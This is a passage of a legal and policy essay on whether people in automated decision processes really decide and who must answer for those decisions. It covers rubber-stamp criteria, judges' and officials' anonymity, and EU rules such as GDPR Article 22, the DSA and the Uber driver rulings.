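Wagner proposes seven criteria for judging whether a person really makes a decision or only rubber-stamps it. The table applies these criteria to Cigna's doctors, based on ProPublica's account.

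| Criterion | What suggests a rubber stamp | Cigna's doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has very little time for each case | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | They were doctors, which counts against rubber-stamping |
| Liability | The person will take the legal blame if the system fails | Unclear |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding or distressing work | Unclear |
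| Adaptation | The person has to fit in with the system and not the reverse | They signed batches that the software had prepared |
| Information | The person cannot see everything relevant | They did not open the patients' files |
| Agency | The person lacks the authority to change results, or rarely uses it | They reportedly signed whole batches at once |

The doctors' qualifications made little difference if they never applied them to a patient's records. Wagner gives no thresholds or weights, so the list can't settle a close case. The liability criterion also differs in kind from the others. It suggests that an organisation might want a person in the process to take the blame, but people who carry liability can still make real decisions, as surgeons plainly do. Someone who rarely disagrees with a very accurate program may also be reviewing it carefully. A forum could check by adding deliberately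 wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look instead at the design of the system. They borrow from computability theory, which studies what machines can and cannot calculate, and treat the person as an "oracle" that the program can consult. A question to the person is "real" if the process can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible results. This gives three basic designs, which they illustrate with a route planner:

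- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions. It presents one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
- In endpoint action, the program asks one real question and then stops. The driver chooses from several routes, and that choice is the result.
- In involved interaction, the program asks several real questions along the way, such as when to leave and where to stop, and uses each answer in its next calculation.

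The bicycle contractor's choice between "suspend" and "dismiss" is an endpoint action. A robotaxi that sends several requests for help during one trip is closer to involved interaction. Cigna's process may have looked like endpoint action in a diagram, but if the doctors always signed, it worked like full automation. The formal test shows what a person could change, and Wagner's criteria help show whether they had a realistic chance to change it.

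The test also gives too little weight to the power to stop the program. Chiodo and colleagues call halting it a crucial safety role but do not count it as a different result. Yet a contractor who could only block a suspension would have kept the seller's account open.

### Who should answer?

One principle is that people should answer for what they can control. Wagner argues that people with little agency should not carry much liability, and gives the example of border police whose software flags airline passengers as possible criminals. Officers are formally free to ignore its suggestions, but Wagner, relying partly on conversations with people who know the field, thinks it very unlikely that they do. According to a figure he cites, EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Yet the officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while the software's developers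 are not. Davies likewise holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

This principle protects the contractor from becoming a moral crumple zone. Its weakness is that organisations decide how much control each person has. A marketplace could divide a suspension decision among a program, a contractor and an appeals clerk so that none of them controlled enough of it to answer for the result. Whoever divided the work must therefore answer for how it was divided.

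That is a good reason to hold the organisation answerable. It can reopen the seller's account, pay her and change the quota, and the contractor cannot. Lin's order on Workday refers to an earlier appeals-court decision that individual supervisors were not personally liable under US discrimination law. The judges reasoned that an employer who has to pay damages will quickly correct the employee responsible. As with fines for wrongful suspensions, this works only if the damages are large enough to matter and the employer can trace the decision to that employee.

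A third approach is to share the responsibility. Wagner criticises what he calls "binary liability", the assumption that either a person or a machine must be at fault. European data-protection law has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may try to avoid them by adding a person who has hardly any influence. Wagner would apply the same rules to those cases. He also points to aviation, where a 2014 EU regulation calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. This makes it safer for staff to report problems and lets an investigation look at the whole system.

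Chiodo and colleagues also warn against making scapegoats of the people in the loop. They sort the possible failures into five groups:

- the machine's own faults, such as biased outputs
- the workflow, such as too little time to react
- the interface between person and machine, such as an incomplete display
- the person, through tiredness or too much trust in the machine, for example
- outside pressures, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands

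Only one of these is a failure of the person. The contractor's forty seconds are a fault in the workflow, and a screen that hides the weakness of a match is a fault in the interface.

They also find that when a program consults a person at many points, the result is easier to explain, because each answer leaves a step that outsiders can understand. But it is harder to say whose contribution was decisive. If a robotaxi sends a badly framed question and a remote worker answers carelessly, a good log will show both mistakes but not how to divide the blame. Sharing responsibility can therefore bring back the problem of many hands, unless the law already specifies who is answerable for what.

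Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that having a person review individual cases is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such review, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green concludes that most of the research shows people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto low-level staff.

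Green instead proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any human review improves the decisions. It would then have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An agency that wanted its staff to review each benefit refusal in a few seconds would have to show in advance that they could catch errors at that speed.

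The proposal puts the burden on the people who design the process, who usually have far more control over it than the reviewer. It is less suited to private companies such as the marketplace, which have no comparable procedure for public approval, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from them. Even with advance approval, someone whose case later goes wrong still needs an organisation to complain to and a record of what the software and the reviewer each did.

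Control and organisational responsibility are easier to reconcile when outsiders and insiders settle different questions. The seller should be able to complain to the marketplace without working out who caused the mistake. The marketplace, or a regulator with access to its records, can then use evidence about who had control to decide whether to retrain the contractor, change the quota or recover the money from the software supplier, much as a British insurer can recover money after a crash.

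## Must judges and officials be named?

An organisation can answer for a decision without naming the person who made it. Courts have long had to decide when that is enough, and it depends on who made the decision. In England the public is almost always entitled to know a judge's name. But a British civil servant can take a decision in the minister's name, and the affected person may never learn which civil servant made it. US law requires officials who make certain decisions to consider the evidence themselves, but it rarely lets anyone question them about how they did so.

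### The judges in the Sara Sharif case

Sara Sharif was ten when her father and stepmother murdered her in Surrey in August 2023. Family courts had dealt with her family since before she was born, and in 2019 a judge had ordered that she live with the couple. About a month after her death, two freelance journalists, Louise Tickle and Hannah Summers, asked for the papers from those earlier cases. The BBC and other news organisations later joined their request.

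Mr Justice Williams, a High Court judge, let the press see and publish many of the papers. In December 2024, as the murder trial was ending, he also banned the press from naming the social workers, the experts and the three judges who had taken part. Nobody had asked him to protect the judges, and he had heard no argument on the point. According to the Court of Appeal's *Louise Tickle v The BBC* (2025), he expected a "social media pile on" and thought the names would add too little to the story to outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

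He gave fuller reasons nine days later. BBC's *Sara Sharif family court judges named after appeal* reports that he feared a "virtual lynch mob" and thought the public should scrutinise the system rather than individuals, because the earlier decisions were unremarkable given what the courts knew at the time. The Independent reported that he compared holding the professionals accountable for Sara's death to blaming the lookout on the Titanic for its sinking.

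The journalists appealed, and the appeal court asked the three judges for their views. None had sought anonymity, but all now had serious concerns about their own safety and their families', partly because of the inflammatory commentary that had followed Williams's judgment. Two, who had played only a small part in the case and had since retired, thought their names should stay secret. The third was still a judge and took no position. Financial Remedies Journal's *Louise Tickle & Anor v The BBC & Ors* quotes a warning from the head of security at the courts service that anyone could easily find the judges' home addresses online, and that a hate campaign could put them and their families in danger.

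On 24 January 2025 the Court of Appeal lifted the ban on naming the judges, mainly because Williams had no power to impose it in the circumstances. Judges hold a crucial public office and must normally sit in public. Anyone who accepts the job should expect that, because public scrutiny of judges is, in the court's words, "essential to the rule of law". Even a judge who hears a case in private must be named. The three names were also already public, at least in theory. UK Human Rights Blog's *Judicial Anonymity* explains that they appeared on the court's orders and in the daily lists of hearings.

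The only possible basis for the ban was the Human Rights Act, which forbids courts to act incompatibly with rights that judges share with everyone else, such as the right to life and the right to a private life. But Williams had no evidence of a threat to these judges, and the appeal court held that he should not have drawn on his own experience to imagine one. If he was worried, he could have warned the courts service. The appeal court also found that he "got rather carried away" and had treated the press unfairly.

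Under the ruling, a court may withhold a judge's name only if it has specific and compelling evidence of a risk to that judge. It must also be satisfied that other security measures could not deal with the risk and that the danger is grave enough to override open justice.

The press had to wait seven days before publishing the names, so that the courts service could arrange protection. A week is probably enough time to improve the locks and brief the police, but hardly enough to remove a home address from the internet. The head of the judiciary in England and Wales set up a taskforce on judges' security at about the time the names were published.

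Naming the judges let journalists look up their other decisions and let readers notice a personal connection, which a label used in only one family's case would not. The BBC could also report that one judge, Alison Raeside, had sat on the first hearing involving Sara, the last one and most of those in between, so she had known the family's history for more than six years when she approved the move in 2019. The press could have shown this with a label such as "Judge 3", which the appeal court used.

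A named person can also take blame that several people share. In January 2013 Raeside turned down the council's request to put the children in foster care, but by September the social workers were themselves recommending that the children stay at home under supervision. In 2019 a social worker recommended that Sara live with her father and stepmother. The appeal left the ban on naming social workers in place, so the public learned who had made the order but not who had recommended it. The best protection against unfair blame was the material that Williams himself had released, which showed readers what Raeside had been told. Without it, naming her would have been much harder to defend.

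### Decisions in the minister's name

British government departments work on a different principle, named after a 1943 case in which a company called Carltona challenged an order requisitioning its factory. The Commissioners of Works, headed by a minister, held the power to requisition, but a civil servant in the ministry had made the decision. The court upheld the decision. Lord Greene explained that ministers have so many functions that "no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

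Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. In 1990 the courts applied this to deportation and held that immigration officials could decide, on the Home Secretary's behalf, to issue a notice of intention to deport. The Home Secretary may therefore never have heard of the person who receives the notice.

Parliament can require a minister to decide in person, and courts sometimes find that it has done so even when the law doesn't say so explicitly. Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, was interned without trial in 1973 under an order signed by a junior minister, and was convicted of twice trying to escape. The law allowed a junior minister to sign such an order, but only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that the person was involved in terrorism. There was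 no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered Adams's case. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of State had to consider it personally, and quashed the convictions.

Lord Kerr, who wrote the judgment, considered the wording and structure of the law, how serious the consequences were for the person affected, and the workload. A later Secretary of State had personally considered every detention order of this kind, so the task was manageable. By contrast, ministers had to consider 274 life sentence cases in 1990, and the courts had accepted that junior ministers could decide how long those prisoners must serve before release became possible.

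Adams appealed more than forty years after the order. In 1974 a government lawyer had advised that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to decide personally. Adams learned of that advice only in 2009, after the government released its old files. An affected person who sees only the minister's name or a junior minister's signature on a decision can't tell who considered the case.

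### Officials' names in court papers

The Carltona principle settles who answers for a decision, but not whether the officials behind it can stay anonymous once somebody challenges it in court. In *SSHD & Ors v IAB & Ors* (2024), the government argued that most of them could, and the Court of Appeal rejected that argument.

The claimants were challenging regulations that let landlords house asylum seekers in shared houses without the usual licence. In a judicial review like this one, a public body has a "duty of candour", meaning it must explain to the court how it reached its decision. The government chose to do that by handing over more than 500 pages of documents. It had blacked out most of the names of civil servants below the senior grades, a group that makes up about 98% of the civil service.

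It gave several reasons. One director general said that junior officials advise but do not decide, and that a senior official is always accountable for their advice. Naming junior officials could expose them to abuse, as happened to a Home Office employee who presented a case at a tribunal and then received a stream of hostile messages from the man who lost. Officials had also come to expect confidentiality, and those who feared publicity might give less candid advice or avoid public service altogether.

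The claimants' lawyers replied that the last argument was circular, because officials expected confidentiality only if departments kept blacking out their names. The Court of Appeal added that the government's guidance on disclosure contained nothing about removing names, so officials who had read it had no reason to expect anonymity. The example of harassment did not persuade the court either, because tribunal decisions always name the advocates, and the law already allows injunctions and prosecutions against people who harass them. Lord Justice Bean thought government security systems could deal with abusive emails.

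His strongest argument was that a reader may miss what a document means if the names are blacked out. A judge following a long chain of emails needs to know who wrote to whom, who was only copied in, and whether the person who raised a doubt in one message is the person who dropped it in the next. Both sides agreed that the result of the case did not depend on who the officials were, and nobody was trying to blame a particular official, but the names still helped a reader follow the reasoning.

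The government offered to replace the names with codes. The High Court judge who first heard the dispute called that laborious and prone to error, and thought it would make the papers harder to follow even if nobody made a mistake. This is a good objection to replacing names by hand across hundreds of pages afterwards. It is weaker where an office gives every decision-maker a reviewer code from the start and records it automatically with each decision.

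Bean called routine redaction "inimical to open government". Departments can still remove a name for a good and specific reason, such as national security or evidence of a real risk to someone's safety, and they can usually remove contact details. He wrote that if Parliament wants civil servants to have a general right to anonymity in these cases, it should pass a law granting one.

The ruling is narrower than the one about judges. It covers documents that a public body discloses in judicial review, and it gives nobody a right to see an official's name on a refusal letter. Most affected people never go to court. In evidence for an earlier case, a health department official said the department consistently withheld junior staff's names when answering freedom of information requests.

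In that earlier case, about contracts for protective equipment during the Covid pandemic, the judge also reached a compromise. The department could keep junior officials' names out of the public papers, but it had to give the full versions to the claimant's lawyers and six of the claimant's representatives, which let them follow the evidence. They had to keep those versions confidential.

### The Kansas City stockyards

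In the 1930s, the US Supreme Court dealt with a more basic worry, that the person who signed a decision might not have considered it at all. A 1921 law let the Secretary of Agriculture set the fees that agencies charged for buying and selling livestock, but only after a "full hearing". In 1933 the Secretary set maximum fees for the agencies at the Kansas City stockyards, and they sued. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had ignored their arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him in private. An acting secretary had heard the oral arguments, but the Secretary signed the order.

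The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that if the Secretary of Agriculture had decided without weighing the evidence, the market agencies had not had a hearing. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Whoever made the findings had to weigh the evidence personally, but an examiner could take it, staff could sift and analyse it, and the agencies could argue in writing.

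The government had argued that the power belonged to the Department of Agriculture as a whole, so one official could examine the evidence and another could decide. Hughes objected that one official might then hear all the evidence and reach a conclusion, and another who had heard none of it might overrule him for reasons of policy. Courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive because they assumed he had studied the evidence. If he had not, they had no reason to defer to his findings.

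This conflicts with the Carltona principle less than it seems to. Hughes was dealing with a proceeding that resembled a trial, which he distinguished from ordinary administration. He also said that if the Secretary had assigned the whole matter to the assistant secretary, who had then heard the arguments and made the order, the only question would have been whether the law allowed that delegation. He wanted the same person to weigh the evidence and decide, whatever that person's rank.

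The lower court then had to find out what the Secretary had done, and he testified that he had dipped into the enormous record, read the agencies' written arguments and consulted his officials. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order anyway, because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case against them. But it also said courts should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary".

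The dispute continued over more than half a million dollars in fees that a court was holding. The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the agencies questioned him under oath again. They asked how much of the record he had studied and why he had disregarded a memo in their favour from one of his officials. In the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge in that way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials doing similar work deserved the same protection.

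The two rulings are in tension because an official must weigh the evidence, but someone who suspects that the official did not do so usually can't question the official about it. The limit is reasonable because without it, officials would spend much of their time being cross-examined in court by losing parties and would probably consult their staff less freely. But it also makes the duty announced in 1936 hard to enforce. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed such questioning where there is strong evidence of bad faith, or where an agency has left no adequate explanation of its decision. Otherwise, courts have to rely on the written reasons and the record.

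### Three models of public answerability

In these cases, public bodies can answer for a decision in three ways. A named individual can answer for it, the holder of a named office can answer for the unnamed people who made it, or the institution can answer as a whole, as the US government wanted the Department of Agriculture to do.

| Who answers | What a forum can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
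| A named individual, such as an English judge | Conflicts of interest, the person's other decisions, and whether the same person heard the evidence and decided | The person's thinking beyond the stated reasons, and often how much advisers shaped the result |
| A named office with an unnamed decider, such as a minister acting through officials | Whether the office had the power to decide and gave lawful reasons; Parliament can also question the minister | Which official considered the case, how well qualified that official was, and whether the same official decided similar cases |
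| An institution as a whole | Whether the result was lawful, whether the institution followed its own procedure, and whether it put mistakes right | Whether any one person weighed all the evidence, and whose view prevailed if staff disagreed |

The stockyard agencies could accuse the Secretary of bias because they knew who was deciding. After he wrote to the New York Times criticising the Supreme Court's 1938 ruling, they asked him to step aside. The Court rejected the accusation, reasoning that an official can hold strong views and still judge a case fairly.

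As with Cigna's doctors, the Secretary's signature did not show whether he had considered the evidence. To find out, a forum needs a record of what the decider received and the reasons they gave. It can have that record under any of the three models.

One practical advantage of making an office answerable, rather than an individual, is that someone can still respond after the person who made the decision has left. Two of the three judges in the Sharif case had retired by the time anyone asked about their decisions, and a retired judge can't reopen a case or change how a court works. The stockyards dispute lasted eleven years and more than one person served as Secretary during it, but whoever held the post had to defend the order or make a new one.

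## What must companies say about the people who decide?

In England the public is almost always entitled to know a judge's name, but no such rule applies to companies when they suspend an account, refuse a claim or take down a post. What they must tell the affected person depends on the country, the industry and often on whether software decided alone. The European Union has the most developed rules, and its lawmakers wrote many of them out of concern about machines deciding without people. Companies there often have to disclose that they used a machine to make a decision, but seldom that a person was involved.

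### That a person took part

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Zwenne (2024), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, lists refusing a welfare benefit, imposing a traffic fine and ending a contract as legal effects.

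A company may fully automate such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. It must also disclose that the decision is automated and give meaningful information about its logic.

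Much therefore depends on what counts as "solely" automated. In 2018 European data-protection regulators adopted guidance under which human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Zwenne (2022) quotes the guidance's example of a decision that is not solely automated, in which software produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

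Rubber-stamping therefore counts as automation, and a company that does it must give people the same explanation as if no reviewer existed. In the faux automation example, however, the contractor who suspended the bicycle seller had a real choice, so Article 22 would not apply. That article would not require the marketplace to explain the software's logic or mention the contractor. Falsely claiming that software had decided might breach the GDPR's general duty to handle personal data fairly and transparently, but that duty is vague, and people have to suspect the truth before they can complain.

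Article 22 can still apply when a person has the final say. The German company Schufa scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and it argued that the banks using its scores made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In lecture slides from 2024, Zwenne raises a similar question about tax. When software picks the returns that an inspector will check by hand, is that selection a separate decision or only one step in a partly automated process? If it is only a step, the inspector's involvement would take the software's choice outside Article 22.

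Britain has written the idea behind the European guidance into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also lets companies make more decisions this way than the GDPR does, as long as they provide safeguards.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to dealing with faux automation. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it must send the user a "statement of reasons". The statement must explain how the platform used automation in reaching the decision, and whether automation detected the content. If the bicycle marketplace operated in the EU, it would probably have to distinguish the two steps that its email combined, because software found the match but did not decide on the suspension.

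All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Platforms mark each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. A decision could be marked "partially automated" whether a contractor weighed the evidence or could only confirm the software's proposal. The platforms also fill in the forms themselves. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. It found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's records.

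### That the person was competent

The best-known case about hidden reviewers began when Uber messaged four drivers in Britain and Portugal to say that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described the alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, near Uber's European headquarters, and argued that software alone had dismissed them.

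Uber replied that people had made the decisions. The law firms' summaries BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* and De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describe the process as Uber presented it:

1. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud.
2. Staff on a specialised risk team investigated each signal. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.
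3. Uber deactivated the account only if two members of the team agreed.

In March 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's process included "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of that process (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

The drivers did better on appeal, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held on 4 April 2023 that Uber had dismissed three of the four by solely automated means. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's contribution was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is from *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers.

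The court reached this conclusion partly because the team worked from an office in Krakow and there was no evidence that anyone on it had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures of the team talking to a temporarily blocked driver before making a final decision. Uber also had not made clear the "qualifications and level of knowledge" of the staff involved.

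The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court called the human review "symbolic" because Uber had not provided enough evidence that it was anything more. It did not establish how carefully the two employees in Krakow had studied each file. The GDPR generally requires a company to be able to show that it has complied. Zwenne's 2024 slides discuss a case from about three weeks before the Uber ruling, in which an Amsterdam court made Facebook prove that it had properly informed its users, partly because the company held most of the relevant facts.

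The ruling still changes what a company has to say. In 2021 Uber only had to describe a team, a protocol and a rule that two people must agree, but in 2023 it also had to show what those people knew and how they had affected the result. A company that wants a court to treat its decisions as human therefore has a reason to disclose a good deal about its reviewers, though it need not name them.

An interview is helpful evidence because a reviewer who talks to the driver can learn something that was not in the software's data. But it is a poor test by itself, since an interviewer may have no power to reinstate anyone, and a careful reviewer may clear a driver using only the file. Uber could have made a stronger case with figures on how long each review took and how often the team cleared a driver whom ERAF had flagged. Those figures would have been evidence of time and agency, two of the criteria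 Wagner proposes for recognising a rubber stamp.

#### What Uber had to explain

The court issued two other rulings the same day, one on drivers' access to their data at Uber and one on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš (2023) analyses all three in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The companies had to disclose the factors in their automated decisions and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", with enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that refusing to disclose anything at all was neither proportionate nor necessary, since they could release part of the information.

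Metikoš thinks the court was wrong to limit this right to solely automated decisions. The GDPR's wording could also support a broader right, and in 2020 the Austrian regulator granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a driver who loses an account because a reviewer relied heavily on a fraud score may learn less about the score than a driver dismissed by software alone. The fourth Uber driver was in that position. Because the interview made it plausible that a person had decided, the driver had no right under this provision to learn how the software worked.

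A company can escape the duty to explain its software by adding a human reviewer with real influence, and it then has no matching duty to explain the reviewer's judgment. This creates an odd incentive to add reviewers. Their influence may lead to better decisions, but the affected person could end up with less information.

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation it owed them. Uber had forfeited €584,000 in penalties, and another €4,000 would accrue each day, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had responded to the April ruling only with further information about the human review, and it argued again that the decisions had not been automated.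 The judge refused to reopen that question. She thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information because it did not want to give an insight into its business model.

Uber was thus willing to discuss its reviewers but reluctant to discuss its software. Companies that practise faux automation do the opposite. In both cases, the company discloses the part of the process that suits it. Uber could gain a legal advantage by emphasising its reviewers, while Nate could gain money by emphasising its software.

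#### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a separate investigation, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber deactivated drivers in two ways without any human intervention. Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

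Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the temporary ones were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers blocked for other reasons, such as suspected fraud. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

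The size of the fine gives other companies a strong reason to put a person in the process and be able to prove what that person does. In 2025 the Dutch authority published draft guidance on what counts as meaningful intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when a case warrants it. The reason to involve a person may weaken, however, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Companies could then automate a decision even where a person could have made it.

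In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a Dutch foundation has brought a class action over how Uber sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. No reviewer could realistically check these decisions one by one, and the foundation argues that both are solely automated.

#### Overseers of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a "high-risk" AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too readily on the output, and override or stop the systems.

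The Act requires competent overseers but doesn't require the organisation to tell the affected person anything about them. A rejected borrower would have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but not to learn how much training the overseer had. A regulator could ask for training records, and the organisation would presumably have to produce them.

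The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses listed above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes managing workers, which could cover software like ERAF. It does not include suspending a seller from a marketplace, so the duties would not help the bicycle seller even then.

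#### Counting content moderators

The DSA is unusual because it makes companies publish facts about their reviewers as a group. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. These platforms must also report the moderators' qualifications and language skills, the training and support they receive, and how accurate moderation is in each language.

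In the first reports, in autumn 2023, YouTube counted 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. X's next report, in 2024, showed almost 20% fewer, and the number of EU languages they covered had fallen from 11 to 7. This gave the European Commission, which was already investigating X, something specific to ask about, and it demanded more details.

The totals are hard to compare, though. A moderator who speaks French and Dutch may appear under both languages, and one who appears under English may spend the day on posts from Canada. Platforms may also differ in whether they count part-time contractors. The Commission introduced a common template to make the reports more consistent, and platforms first had to use it in reports due in early 2026.

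Even perfectly consistent figures would leave out much that matters to someone whose account a platform has suspended, such as how long moderators spend on each case, how many cases they must review each day, and how often two moderators disagree about the same post. An accuracy figure for a whole language can hide one careless reviewer among nine good ones. If a platform reports that it has a thousand well-qualified German speakers, a German user still can't tell whether one of them reviewed a particular post or whether it went to a program or a contractor in a different queue.

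### How to reach a person

Someone who knows that a reviewer exists may still have no way to talk to one. The bicycle seller has a receipt that would settle the matter, so a right to reach a person can be more useful to her than a page of statistics.

The DSA requires platforms to offer users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. Platforms must also give users at least six months to complain about decisions such as suspensions, and must decide those complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", not by automated means alone. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. "Supervision" is also a loose word, since one qualified manager could supervise software that drafts thousands of replies.

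A complaint is of limited use if the user can't submit evidence. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain themselves or attach supporting documents. Under such a system, a second reviewer in the seller's case would look at the same two photographs.

The EU's Platform Work Directive has stronger rules, but only for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker is entitled to an explanation and to a contact person who can discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons" behind the decision. The contact person must have the competence, training and authority to do the job. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed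 the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

If these rules had applied to the Uber drivers, much of their case would have been unnecessary. Uber would have had to leave the decision to a person, explain it in writing by the day it took effect, and provide someone to talk to. The right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supports, which closes the gap that worried Metikoš. Most of the rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees, which matters because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers are independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*).

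The directive does not say that the contact person must be the decider, and at a large platform the two will usually be different people. A contact person with real authority can still pass on new evidence and get the decision changed, but one without it would be like the motor-vehicle clerk who listens politely and can do nothing.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, a courier has to rely on existing law, which national courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The Commission may also bring proceedings against the country.

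From 1 January 2027, a simpler California law, AB 1609, will require companies with revenue above $500 million to connect a customer to a human, or schedule a return call, within 15 minutes. Fines can reach $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customer-service software companies are already building this handoff into their products, and one, Zendesk, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

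Customers can easily check for themselves whether a company met a time limit, while a court needs evidence to decide whether a reviewer was competent. But the quickest way for a company to meet a limit is to hire people to answer calls, whether or not they can reopen an account. Customers can then wait for an agent who only reads them the chatbot's answer.

Many people don't know that they can ask for a human to step in when software makes a decision about them. PPC Land reports that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of this right, according to a survey that the Dutch data-protection authority published in April 2026.

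### Who the person was

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with employees' names in a 2023 case about Pankki S, a Finnish bank. J.M. was both an employee and a customer of the bank. In 2014 J.M. learned that colleagues had looked at J.M.'s customer data during the last two months of 2013. By May 2018 the bank had dismissed J.M., who then asked who had looked at the data, exactly when, and why.

The bank explained the reason but refused to give the names. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with the same surname. The bank had wanted to find out whether J.M. was the debtor, which might have been a conflict of interest. The Finnish data-protection authority sided with the bank, and J.M. went to court.

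On 22 June 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that J.M. was entitled to know when staff had consulted J.M.'s data and for what purposes. The GDPR also gives people a right to know who receives their data, but employees acting under their employer's authority and on its instructions do not count as recipients. J.M. could therefore learn their names only if the names were essential for exercising data-protection rights effectively, and only if the court or authority took the employees' rights into account. If J.M. doubted the bank's explanation, the data-protection authority could demand the records and check.

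This is a sensible compromise for ordinary cases. Dates and purposes are usually enough to judge whether a bank had a good reason to open a file, and junior staff don't have to face an angry customer. It works less well when the customer suspects a particular employee of a grudge, because the customer may need the name to explain why the name matters. An employee also has a weaker claim to anonymity when acting outside the employer's instructions, for example by looking up a former partner out of curiosity.

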